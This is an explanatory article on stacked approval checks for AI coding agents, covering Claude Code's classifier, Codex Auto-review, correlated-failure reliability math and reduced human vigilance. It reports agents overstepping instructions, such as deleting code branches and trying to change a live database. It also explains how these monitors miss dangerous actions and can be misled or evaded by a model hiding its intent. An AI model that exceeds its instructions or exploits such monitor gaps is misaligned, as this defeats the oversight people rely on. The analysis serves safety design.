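# Stacked approvals for AI agent actions: do more checks add safety or diffuse responsibility?

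## How agent actions are approved, and the two doubts about adding checks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send messages as well as write text. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers add checks that a proposed action must pass before it runs. There are often several in a row, such as a list of fixed rules, a second AI model that reads the proposal, and a person who clicks "approve". An approval layer is any check, automated or human, that can stop a proposed action or escalate it, which means passing it to another checker for a decision. Several layers make up a stack.

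Three stacked checks seem likely to catch more than a single check. How much more depends on whether the checks miss the same actions and whether human reviewers stay careful when they know others are also checking.

A layer makes an error when it lets a dangerous action through, which is called a miss, or when it stops or escalates a harmless one, which is called a false alarm. A joint miss is a dangerous action that every layer in the stack lets through.

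### One deletion, three layers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up unused resources in a company's cloud account. The agent finds a database with no recent activity, assumes it is left over from testing, and prepares a command to delete it. But the database holds customer orders. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists similar incidents from its own offices, including an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that tried to change a live database.

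The fixed rules come first. Each rule compares the command's text with a pattern and, if they match, allows the command, denies it or asks a person. Rules are fast and predictable, but they don't account for what a command means. For instance, Anthropic warns users that a rule for "git push" does not match the same push with an extra option in the middle. Similarly, a rule against deleting databases can miss a deletion if the agent puts it in a script and then runs the script.

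The next check is the AI judge, a language model that reads the proposed action and decides whether it should go ahead. It can work out what the script would do, but it also has to decide whether the developer asked for this, which is often harder. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its own AI judge had missed and found that, in most cases, the judge had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission that covered the action.

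Last, a person receives a request for approval. In *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends that the request contain the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the session history. This lets the approver decide quickly, but if the agent has reasoned that the database is left over from testing, the approver reads that reasoning too.

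The stack's effect depends largely on how its builders connect the layers. Some layers hold a veto, meaning that each can stop the action alone. If all three layers examine the deletion and each holds a veto, the database is lost only if all three miss the mistake. Adding another veto can then only reduce the number of misses, provided the other layers keep working as before, but it also produces more false alarms.

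A layer that escalates sends only its doubtful cases to the next layer and lets the rest run, so the next layer never sees the dangers the first one missed. The next layer can clear false alarms, but it adds a miss whenever it clears a real danger by mistake. Anthropic measured this tradeoff in an early version of its AI judge, which worked in two stages. A quick first stage leaned towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsidered only what the first had flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because people switch the checks off when a tool interrupts them too often. But adding the second check did make the system less safe in the narrow sense that it missed more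 real dangers.

Other checks review an action after it has run. They can lead to a repair or a warning, but they cannot restore a deleted database that has no backup. Strictly, such a check is not an approval layer for that action, though it may be one for the next step. For example, OpenAI runs an automated reviewer on every batch of code changes that its staff submit. The review happens too late to stop the agent from writing a bad line, but early enough to keep the line out of the product.

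AWS's guidance combines these arrangements. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, an operator is notified of medium-risk ones, and a person must approve anything high-risk or irreversible. An automated filter removes clear policy violations before they reach human reviewers, and if the first reviewer does not respond in time, the request can go to a second.

### Claude Code's auto mode

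Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In Manual mode, it asks the user before running most commands that change files or reach the network. In auto mode, an AI judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier, makes most of those decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

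Each action goes through a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles it:

1. The user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule puts it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run at once. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let the agent bypass everything after them.
2. Automatic approval of actions that only read, and of edits inside the project folder, apart from a list of protected files.
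3. The classifier, for nearly everything else.

By default the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whichever Claude model the agent uses. Claude Code passes it the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple look-ups, and the project's standing instructions. It withholds the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, because an attacker could plant hostile instructions in web pages and files, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier therefore often cannot tell whether the agent looked up or made up a target the user never mentioned. Anthropic has restored some context in a few cases. For example, before a command that could destroy uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

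A separate input probe scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and attaches a warning before the agent receives them. This lowers the chance that the agent proposes a dangerous action, but the probe cannot stop an action, so it is not an approval layer in the sense above.

The database deletion would reach the classifier. Its default rules block the agent from deleting a resource that holds data and that the agent did not create in the session, unless the user named that resource. "Clean up unused resources" would not count as permission, but a request to delete that database by name would. Anthropic calls this a soft deny, meaning a block that a clear request can lift. A hard deny applies whatever the user has asked for in the conversation. The built-in example is a block on sending private data to an outside destination.

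When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In a run with no user present, the blocked action does not happen and the agent continues. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

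The fallback shows the user actions that the classifier considers dangerous and lets the user overrule it. It does not show what the classifier has let through, so the user can correct false alarms but not misses. A user who wants a human decision on every push to a shared code repository can write an ask rule, and the user then decides in place of the classifier on commands that match the rule. The deny rules and the classifier form a stack of vetoes, in which either can block an action, but for most actions the classifier and the user do not.

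### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts from a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, the agent normally works without network access and can change files only in its workspace. Inside the boundary it acts freely. To cross it, the agent must request approval, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second Codex agent answers that request in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant": the boundary stays where it was. (The description dates from May 2026. OpenAI released a new version around the start of August, so some details may have changed.)

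*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the flow with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

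The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and, unlike Claude Code's classifier, the outputs of those calls. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does, and it does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. With the outputs, the reviewer could notice that the supposedly unused database holds recent orders. But the outputs may also contain planted instructions, in which case the reviewer reads the same text that misled the agent. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier, which shields it from instructions planted there but also hides evidence such as the recent orders.

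Codex is stricter after repeated refusals. It ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which takes the approval into account and may still refuse, so both must agree. Auto-review doesn't examine actions that need no permission. If the database is a file in the agent's own workspace, the sandbox lets the agent delete it without review.

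### Why developers stack checks

The usual reason for adding checks is defence in depth, the security engineering idea that every barrier will sometimes fail, so another should stand behind it. Anthropic uses the phrase for auto mode, and OpenAI uses it for its code reviewer. Anthropic's argument about prompt injection is the most specific version of this reasoning. A planted instruction must get past the input probe and then steer the agent into an action that the classifier, which has not read the planted text, judges both safe and in line with the user's wishes. Anthropic says "the two layers compound" and that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone.

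The argument depends on the two checks examining different evidence. Anthropic similarly argues that an agent that hides its intentions from a monitor reading its written reasoning may still reveal them through its actions, and vice versa. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate model whose only job is to judge the request should do better than the main agent, because the main agent's job of finishing the task creates pressure to treat a boundary as another obstacle.

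Developers also want fewer interruptions for the human approver. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode.

Neither company presents its AI judge as sufficient. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also say Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model can make a harmful request look benign or do damage inside the sandbox.

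European law requires a second human check in one area, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a camera image against a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (current consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's *Recital 73*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the severe consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the requirement. It allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough.

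The rule does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027 for this class of systems. The Act also does not specify what "separately" requires. Neither the article nor the recital expressly requires a blinded check, in which the second person works without seeing the first person's result, and even two blinded checkers would start from the same proposed match.

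### The two doubts

The first doubt is correlated failure. Defence in depth works best when layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Miss rates then multiply, so if two layers each miss one dangerous action in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. In common-mode failure, by contrast, several layers fail together because of a shared cause or weakness.

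One likely source is a shared scorer, the model or rule set that rates how dangerous an action is, because more than one layer may rely on it. Suppose a company's software rates each action from 0 to 10, sends anything above 6 to a person, and shows that person the rating. If the scorer misclassifies the order database as test data and rates its deletion at 2, the action is not sent to the person. If it reaches the person by some other route, they see the same reassuring 2, so both layers depend on one mistaken rating.

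Both products also have subtler kinds of sharing between agent and reviewer. Claude Code uses a Claude model to judge a Claude agent, and where Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the substitute is often the same model that proposed the action. Codex's reviewer is also a Codex agent. Separate instructions and a separate view of the evidence should remove some of the overlap, but only measurement can show how much.

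The second doubt is that people put less effort into a check when it is one of several. This can happen for different reasons, which studies and product announcements often fail to distinguish.

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for acting because others could act too. For example, an approver might only glance at the deletion request, thinking that security will look at it as well, even if it is the first request of the day. Social loafing is a related effect in which people put less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Both effects require other checkers, or at least the belief that there are some.

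Approval fatigue is declining attention after many approval requests, and it would affect even an approver who was the only safeguard. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right, so it can affect a rested person with few requests to answer. The AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of a related tendency, "automation bias", which is the habit of relying too much on a system's output.

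Findings about fatigue are weak evidence about diffusion of responsibility, and vice versa. In an Anthropic test, for instance, 1,053 paid coders approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown and did worse as sessions grew longer. That suggests fatigue, but the test cannot show diffusion of responsibility because it did not vary whether the coders believed anyone else was checking.

Assigning blame afterwards is a separate problem. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent that is told to buy cake ingredients but buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that deployed it, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. This accountability problem would exist even if all four had been paying full attention.

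The distinctions matter most when a company puts an AI judge in front of a human approver. The person receives fewer requests, which should reduce fatigue and help them pay attention. But they may also pay less attention, out of complacency because the judge is usually right, and through diffusion of responsibility because they are no longer the only safeguard. A simple before-and-after comparison shows only the net effect.

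## Theory of correlated failure: what happens when layers miss the same cases

When layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. If a rule filter and an AI judge each miss one dangerous action in ten, both will miss the same action one time in a hundred. A third independent layer with the same miss rate lowers this to one in a thousand.

The rule, by which three mediocre checks seem to equal one excellent check, holds only if the judge's miss rate on dangerous actions that the filter has missed equals its miss rate on dangerous actions in general. Testing each layer separately cannot show whether the two rates are equal. If the filter's misses are unusually hard to recognise, the judge will do worse on them than its test score suggests. Reliability engineers ran into this problem decades ago with duplicated hardware and software, and their models apply to approval layers with little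 change.

### A shared cause sets a floor

The simplest correction separates misses specific to one layer from misses that a common cause produces in all of them. Suppose every layer looks up resources in the same inventory, and the inventory lists the order database as test data. Then the filter, the judge and the person may all approve the deletion, however well each works otherwise.

Engineers describe the size of the shared part with the beta factor (β). Yang's study of approval layers for agent actions, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), describes β as the probability that, when one channel fails, the same cause makes the other channels fail too.

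Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and β, the share of those misses due to a common cause, is 0.10. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, each layer misses 100. Every layer misses the same 10 because of the common cause, and each misses another 90 for its own reasons. If those other misses are independent, two layers will both miss about 8 actions by chance (0.09 × 0.09 × 1,000). Both layers therefore miss about 18 actions in total, or 1.8%, where the multiplication rule predicts 1%. With three layers, chance accounts for fewer than one shared miss, and the joint miss rate is about 1.1%, against a prediction of 0.1%.

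Adding more layers cannot bring the rate below 1%, because the same 10 actions get past every layer. A fourth layer would lower the rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving β with three layers would lower it to about 0.6%. So once a stack has two or three layers, removing a weakness they share can help far more than adding another layer with the same weakness.

The main difficulty is estimating β, because that requires data on joint failures and a newly built stack of AI judges has none. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats either every layer or none.

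### Some actions are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if they share no components. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied a technique for critical systems such as flight control, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. They assumed that the teams worked independently, so that on any given input, one version's failure makes another's no more or less likely. They proved that if some inputs are harder than others, the versions still fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts.

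Suppose that 80% of dangerous actions are easy to recognise, and an approval layer misses only 1% of them. The other 20% are hard, like a deletion inside a script with a harmless name, and the layer misses 46% of those. Its overall miss rate is 10% (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.46). If two such layers err independently within each group, both miss an easy action with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.46 × 0.46. Their overall joint miss rate is about 4.2%, roughly four times the 1% that the multiplication rule predicts.

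This happens because a miss is evidence that the action is hard. A dangerous action has a 20% chance of being hard before the filter examines it and a 92% chance after the filter misses it, because nearly all misses are hard actions. The judge therefore misses about 42% of the dangerous actions that the filter let through, although it misses only 10% of all dangerous actions.

In general, the joint miss rate of two such layers is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across actions. Here the square is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0324. The variance is zero only if every action is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed in an experiment that separately written programs do not fail independently.

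Accurate layers have the same problem, sometimes in a more extreme form. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which no software version ever fails on 99% of inputs. The average version fails 0.58% of the time, so the multiplication rule predicts that two versions will fail together about 0.003% of the time. Because all the failures fall within the remaining 1% of inputs, the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times the prediction, and adding the second version removes only about a third of the first version's failures.

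For layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, the joint miss rates compare as follows:

| Number of layers | Independent failures | Common cause (β = 0.10) | Varying difficulty (80% easy, 20% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Varying difficulty raises the joint miss rate more than the common cause does in a short stack, but less in a long one. Each new layer still has a 54% chance of catching a hard action, so the joint miss rate keeps falling. If 2% of dangerous actions were impossible for any layer of this kind to recognise, the joint miss rate could never go below 2%.

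These figures are for vetoes. A panel of AI judges that decides by majority gains much less, because a hard action gets through if just two of three judges miss it. With the same mix of easy and hard actions, a panel of three misses 8.8%, barely better than a single judge, whereas it would miss 2.8% if the judges failed independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's example of majority voting, five software versions would meet a target of one failure in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed once difficulty varies. They also showed that where most versions fail on some inputs, adding versions makes failure on those inputs more likely, so a bigger panel can be worse than a smaller one.

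### Layers with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every layer is most likely to fail on the same actions. That may be roughly right for two AI judges, but a rule filter fails on different actions. It can miss a deletion inside a script that a judge would understand. However, it cannot mistake a vague request for permission, because it does not process the user's request.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is positive if the actions that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both layers miss the same action less often than they would if they failed independently.

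Suppose 20% of dangerous actions are hard for the filter and 20% are hard for the judge, with the same miss rates as before. If the two sets are identical, the pair misses 4.2% of dangerous actions. If half of each set overlaps, the pair misses 2.2%. If the sets overlap as much as chance would produce, 4% of dangerous actions are hard for both, the multiplication rule holds, and the pair misses 1%. If no action is hard for both, the pair misses only about 0.2%.

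Showing that negative covariance is possible is much easier than showing that a particular pair of layers has it. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from one experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived, and at the time they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They did think it reasonable to believe that two methods never find exactly the same cases hard, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's model the pessimistic extreme. This fits Yang's finding that a rule filter paired with an AI judge came closer to the multiplication rule than two AI judges did.

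Littlewood and Miller also asked how to divide a fixed number of layers among a few methods. If any layer can veto an action and the methods are equally good, the best choice is to use every method and divide the layers among them as evenly as possible. With five layers and three methods, a 2-2-1 split would beat 3-1-1. This result does not carry over to majority voting, where mixing methods can make the system worse.

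How much a second check helps depends on its own accuracy as well as on how much it differs from the first. In the running example, adding a second judge of the same kind brings the joint miss rate to 4.2%. Adding a completely independent filter that misses 30% of dangerous actions would bring it to 3%, so the filter is the better addition even though it misses three times as many dangerous actions as a single judge. If the filter missed half of dangerous actions, the joint miss rate would be 5%, and the second judge would be better.

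### Several gates on one score

Layers that share a scorer may have no separate weaknesses. Suppose three gates use the ratings from the scorer that rates each action from 0 to 10. The first gate stops anything rated above 6, the second anything above 7, and the third anything above 8. Any action rated above 7 or 8 is also rated above 6, so the stack stops exactly what the first gate would stop alone. If the scorer wrongly rates a deletion at 2, the deletion passes all three gates.

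Testing each gate separately would hide this. If the gates individually miss 10%, 14% and 20% of dangerous actions, multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.28%, but the true rate is 10%. Yang gives the general condition: the joint miss rate equals the most accurate layer's miss rate if every other layer also misses everything that layer misses. When the thresholds are equal, both earlier models give the same answer. A dangerous action then gets past either every gate or none, so β is 1 in the common-cause model, and difficulty varies as much as it can in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

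Several thresholds can still be useful. A company might log actions above 4, ask a person about those above 6 and block those above 8, so that higher ratings get stricter responses. But this is one check with three possible responses, so calling it three layers overstates the protection.

The equivalence is exact only if the gates use nothing but the score. A gate that also applies a separate rule adds whatever that rule catches. A person who investigates can add a good deal if the action reaches them and they do more than repeat the rating. Suppose a person reviews every action with the rating in view, follows the rating 60% of the time, and otherwise judges independently with a 10% miss rate. They would miss 64% of the dangerous actions that the scorer rated as safe. If the scorer misses 10%, the two together miss 6.4%, compared with 1% if the person always judged independently.

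### Weaker forms of sharing

In most stacks, the layers share something less than a whole score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which discusses AI systems that write, defend and test software, lists six things that two such systems can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, the checking method, and the standard they check against. Each can overlap partly or completely.

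Running the same judge twice with the same prompt comes closest to a shared score. If the judge's answers vary at random, the second run can catch dangerous actions that the first missed, but only those on which the judge is inconsistent. Suppose the judge always misses 8% of dangerous actions and misses another 4% half the time. On average, 10% get past one run and 9% get past both runs.

A different prompt can make the same model consider other features of an action, such as whether data would be lost instead of whether the user gave permission. This may make the two checks less likely to miss the same cases, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, and a cleverly worded script might fool the model under both prompts.

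A different model from the same vendor may be built on the same base model and has probably gone through similar training and tests. According to Ghanem, changing vendors removes the shared training procedure but only part of the shared lineage, because vendors sometimes build on a common base model or train on another model's outputs. Vendors' training data also overlap, since they all draw on public text and code.

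Layers with separate origins can still depend on the same input. If a rule filter and an AI judge both see only the text of a command, neither can tell that the database holds recent orders. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation regulation, describes one way aircraft designers address a similar problem. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning. Separate inputs reduce the overlap in failures but don't remove it. For example, extreme temperatures tend to come with extreme pressures, and severe shaking can disturb both a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor.

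Finally, every layer may correctly apply the same mistaken policy. If the company's rules allow the deletion of any database that has been inactive for 90 days, and the order database is used only once a year, a filter, a judge and a person who follow the rules will all approve deleting it. Ghanem argues that checks of this kind cannot detect an error in the standard itself, so the people who own the requirements have to review those requirements. Fixed-rule tools avoid a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, but they don't protect against other kinds.

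A judge may also overlook the mistakes that the agent tends to make if both come from the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the judge's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a judge misses 10% of planted mistakes but 25% of its own agent's, the ratio is 2.5, and a test that used only planted mistakes would make the judge look much better than it is. Ghanem also suggests that AI builders, defenders and testers with a common origin all fail together, but presents this as a hypothesis because nobody had yet measured it across all three roles.

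### False alarms add up

A harmless action has to get past every layer, so each added layer can increase the chance that it is stopped. If three layers each independently stop 5% of harmless actions, the stack stops about 14% of them. If no two layers stop the same action, the figure is 15%, and if all three stop the same actions, it stays at 5%. Correlation therefore reduces unnecessary interruptions, although layers that make the same mistakes also add little protection.

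Adding a layer can be a poor trade because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, and each layer misses 10% of those and stops 5% of the harmless ones. The first layer catches 9 dangerous actions and stops about 500 harmless ones. A second, independent layer catches 0.9 more on average and stops about 475 more harmless ones, or roughly 530 false alarms per extra catch. For a third layer, the ratio is about 5,000. These figures assume that the layers' misses are independent. If difficulty varies as in the earlier example, the second layer's ratio rises from 530 to about 820.

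Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm they help prevent. Several hundred interruptions may be acceptable to save a customer database, but not to prevent a mistake that takes a minute to undo. A layer that reviews only what another has flagged avoids the extra false alarms, but it adds misses, as Anthropic found with its two-stage judge.

### Reliability that nobody has tested

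The multiplication rule guides design, but it also lets people claim a level of reliability they have never observed, which is Downer's main criticism. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that safety-critical parts of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, far beyond what laboratory tests can show. With two redundant parts, engineers can show that each fails once in 10,000 uses, multiply, and claim that both fail together once in 100 million. That claim depends on the parts failing independently. Directly measuring independence requires testing the parts together, which runs into the same practical limits the multiplication was supposed to overcome.

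For agent approvals the gap is smaller but similar. To be 99% confident that a layer misses no more than one dangerous action in ten, a company must see it stop about 44 in a row. Three layers that pass this test appear to support a claim of one joint miss in a thousand. The whole stack would have to stop about 4,600 dangerous actions in a row to establish that figure directly at the same confidence, based on the figures Littlewood and colleagues give for safety systems. The test actions would also have to resemble those the agent will propose. Running 4,600 test actions is feasible, unlike a billion flight hours, so at this level a company has little excuse for multiplying the layers' miss rates instead of testing the whole stack. A claim of one in a million would take about 4.6 million test actions.

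Downer also points out that redundancy adds parts that can fail. The mechanism that decides when a backup takes over often has no backup of its own. In an approval stack, that mechanism is the software that sends actions to the layers. If it misclassifies a deletion as a read-only action, no layer examines the deletion.

An extra component can also do harm directly. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that one explodes, so the chance of disaster rises from about 2.8% with two engines to 3.9% with four. An approval layer can also do harm, for example by blocking an urgent repair during an outage.

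Downer's real cases include an airliner that lost all four engines in volcanic ash and the Ariane 5 rocket, whose identical guidance computers failed on the same number. But Downer objects mainly to the calculations, and accepts in the same study that redundancy is an effective engineering tool.

Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same concern about methods for making AI systems safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compare one technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when all of them fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, ten times the chance with the single technique.

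To see which case is closer to the truth, they compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that collude, and deception that emerges early in training. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor would all take few extra resources to add to current training. These three techniques share almost all their weaknesses, largely because they build on the same training process and assume that judging a task is easier than doing it. Two techniques that depart further from current practice avoided most of these weaknesses but would take many more resources. They also saw promise in combining AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, with methods that read and alter a model's internal representations. Debate might expose early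 deception, which could defeat the internal methods, and the internal methods are less vulnerable to collusion than debate is.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. The running example partly supports this, since the independent filter with a 30% miss rate was a better addition than a second judge with a 10% miss rate. But Dung and Mai's comparison is only weak evidence of how much the techniques' failures overlap. It rests on their own reasoning about each technique, which they call exploratory, and does not estimate how often each condition would occur. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions. The comparison leaves out monitoring, so it does not cover approval layers directly.

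### What a correlated layer still catches

A correlated layer can still be useful. In a stack of vetoes, the joint miss rate can never be higher than that of the best layer. In the example with easy and hard actions, the second layer still catches 58% of what the first one misses, although anyone who relied on the 90% given by the multiplication rule would badly overestimate the stack's safety.

Littlewood and colleagues make this reply for software. When either of two identical channels can shut down a plant, replacing one with a different version never makes the system less reliable, because the other channel still runs the old version. All the controlled experiments they knew of found that multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions, and in one project a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. They add that these are averages. In Knight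 and Leveson's data, some three-program voting systems did worse than some single programs.

So a company deciding whether to add a layer needs to know what share of the current stack's misses the new layer would catch and how many false alarms it would add. It does not need to show that the layers fail independently. It should also compare the new layer with other uses of the same money. In the running example, improving the first judge until it missed only 4.2% of dangerous actions would reduce misses as much as adding a second judge, possibly with fewer false alarms.

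All of these calculations assume that adding a layer doesn't change how well the existing ones work. That is reasonable for a rule filter, whose patterns stay the same whatever else is in the stack. But a human approver may behave differently after learning that an AI judge has already checked the action.

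## Theory of reduced effort: why a person may check less when others also check

How much safety a new check adds depends on how carefully the human approver still reads after it is added. Suppose an approver catches 90% of dangerous actions alone, and the company adds an AI judge that also catches 90%, with its misses independent of the approver's. If the approver stays as careful as before, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the approver's catch rate drops to 50%, 5% get past. If the approver stops reading, 10% get past, the same as before the company added the judge.

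Psychologists had explanations for such a drop long before AI agents existed. The explanations give different causes, so they lead to different predictions about which approvers are likely to check less and what would help.

### Witnesses who know that others are present

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested reasons why witnesses to an emergency often do nothing. A witness who knows there are other witnesses may feel less responsible for helping and expect less of the blame for not helping. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing may also assume that somebody has already acted.

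In their experiment, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, then sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording ended. So did 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

The victim needs only one person to respond, so the chance that anyone in the group helps matters more than each individual's chance of helping. Darley and Latané calculated the group's chance as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's chance of helping and n is the number of witnesses. For the percentages above, this gives 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five, so adding witnesses barely changed the chance that the victim would get help. It also made help slower. After 45 seconds, about half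 of the lone witnesses had responded, but none of those who believed there were four others had. The results for one and five witnesses come from only 13 students each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The students said afterwards that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. If approvers are equally poor at noticing the effect, asking them whether they check less carefully won't reveal much.

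The theory predicts that a person will check less carefully whether they review an action before or after an AI judge. The person who checks first can leave the decision to the judge, and the person who checks second can assume the judge has already dealt with any problem. The second person may check even less if they can see the judge's verdict. A witness who sees that nobody has called an ambulance learns that help is still needed, but an approver who sees that the judge has approved a deletion has reason to think nothing is wrong.

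However, the students had already heard the seizure and had to decide whether to act. An approver who misses a dangerous deletion usually hasn't noticed the danger. Diffusion of responsibility explains why someone might not raise a concern, but explaining why an approver might not look for problems requires another theory.

### Effort that nobody can trace

Social loafing is closer to this problem because it concerns how hard people try. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked groups of six men to shout as loudly as they could. The men wore blindfolds and headphones, so in some trials a man could shout alone while believing that others were shouting with him. This removed losses from poor coordination, such as people shouting at slightly different moments, and left only changes in effort. The men produced 82% of their solo sound when they believed one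 other person was shouting, and 74% when they believed five others were.

Latané and colleagues proposed three explanations:

- People may expect others to slack and reduce their own effort to keep things fair.
- They may aim for a result that seems good enough, which is easier to reach with help.
- They may see less connection between their own effort and what they get for it, because nobody can tell who contributed what.

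Under the last explanation, if n people share a reward equally and their contributions cannot be told apart, each gets back only 1/n of what their extra effort earns. With three people, someone who works harder puts in all the extra effort and receives a third of the benefit.

Approval software normally records who approved what, so approvers are not as anonymous as the shouting men. But an approver who studied a script for ten minutes leaves the same entry as one who glanced at it. Their employer can tell them apart only if a dangerous action gets through and somebody notices.

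Approval also differs from shouting in a way that probably makes loafing more tempting. Every shout adds to the total noise, however loud the others are, but in a stack of vetoes, a person who catches a deletion that the AI judge would have blocked anyway doesn't change the outcome.

### Effort depends on what it is expected to achieve

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed a more general account, the collective effort model. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), which tested for loafing in a simulated chemical plant, summarises the model's central claim that people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about an outcome they value. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) similarly traces low effort to three beliefs: that contributing has no value, that it will not affect the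 outcome, or that it is too burdensome.

This implies that an approver's effort depends more on how reliable they think the other layer is than on how many layers there are. An approver has little reason to read closely if they think the AI judge catches nearly everything, and more reason if they think it is poor. In the bystander experiment, the number of people affected how students responded, but the other witness's competence did not seem to. Students responded no more slowly when the other listener claimed to be a premedical student with emergency-ward experience. However, that comparison included only five students, and going for help requires no medical skill, so it is weak evidence against Karau and Williams.

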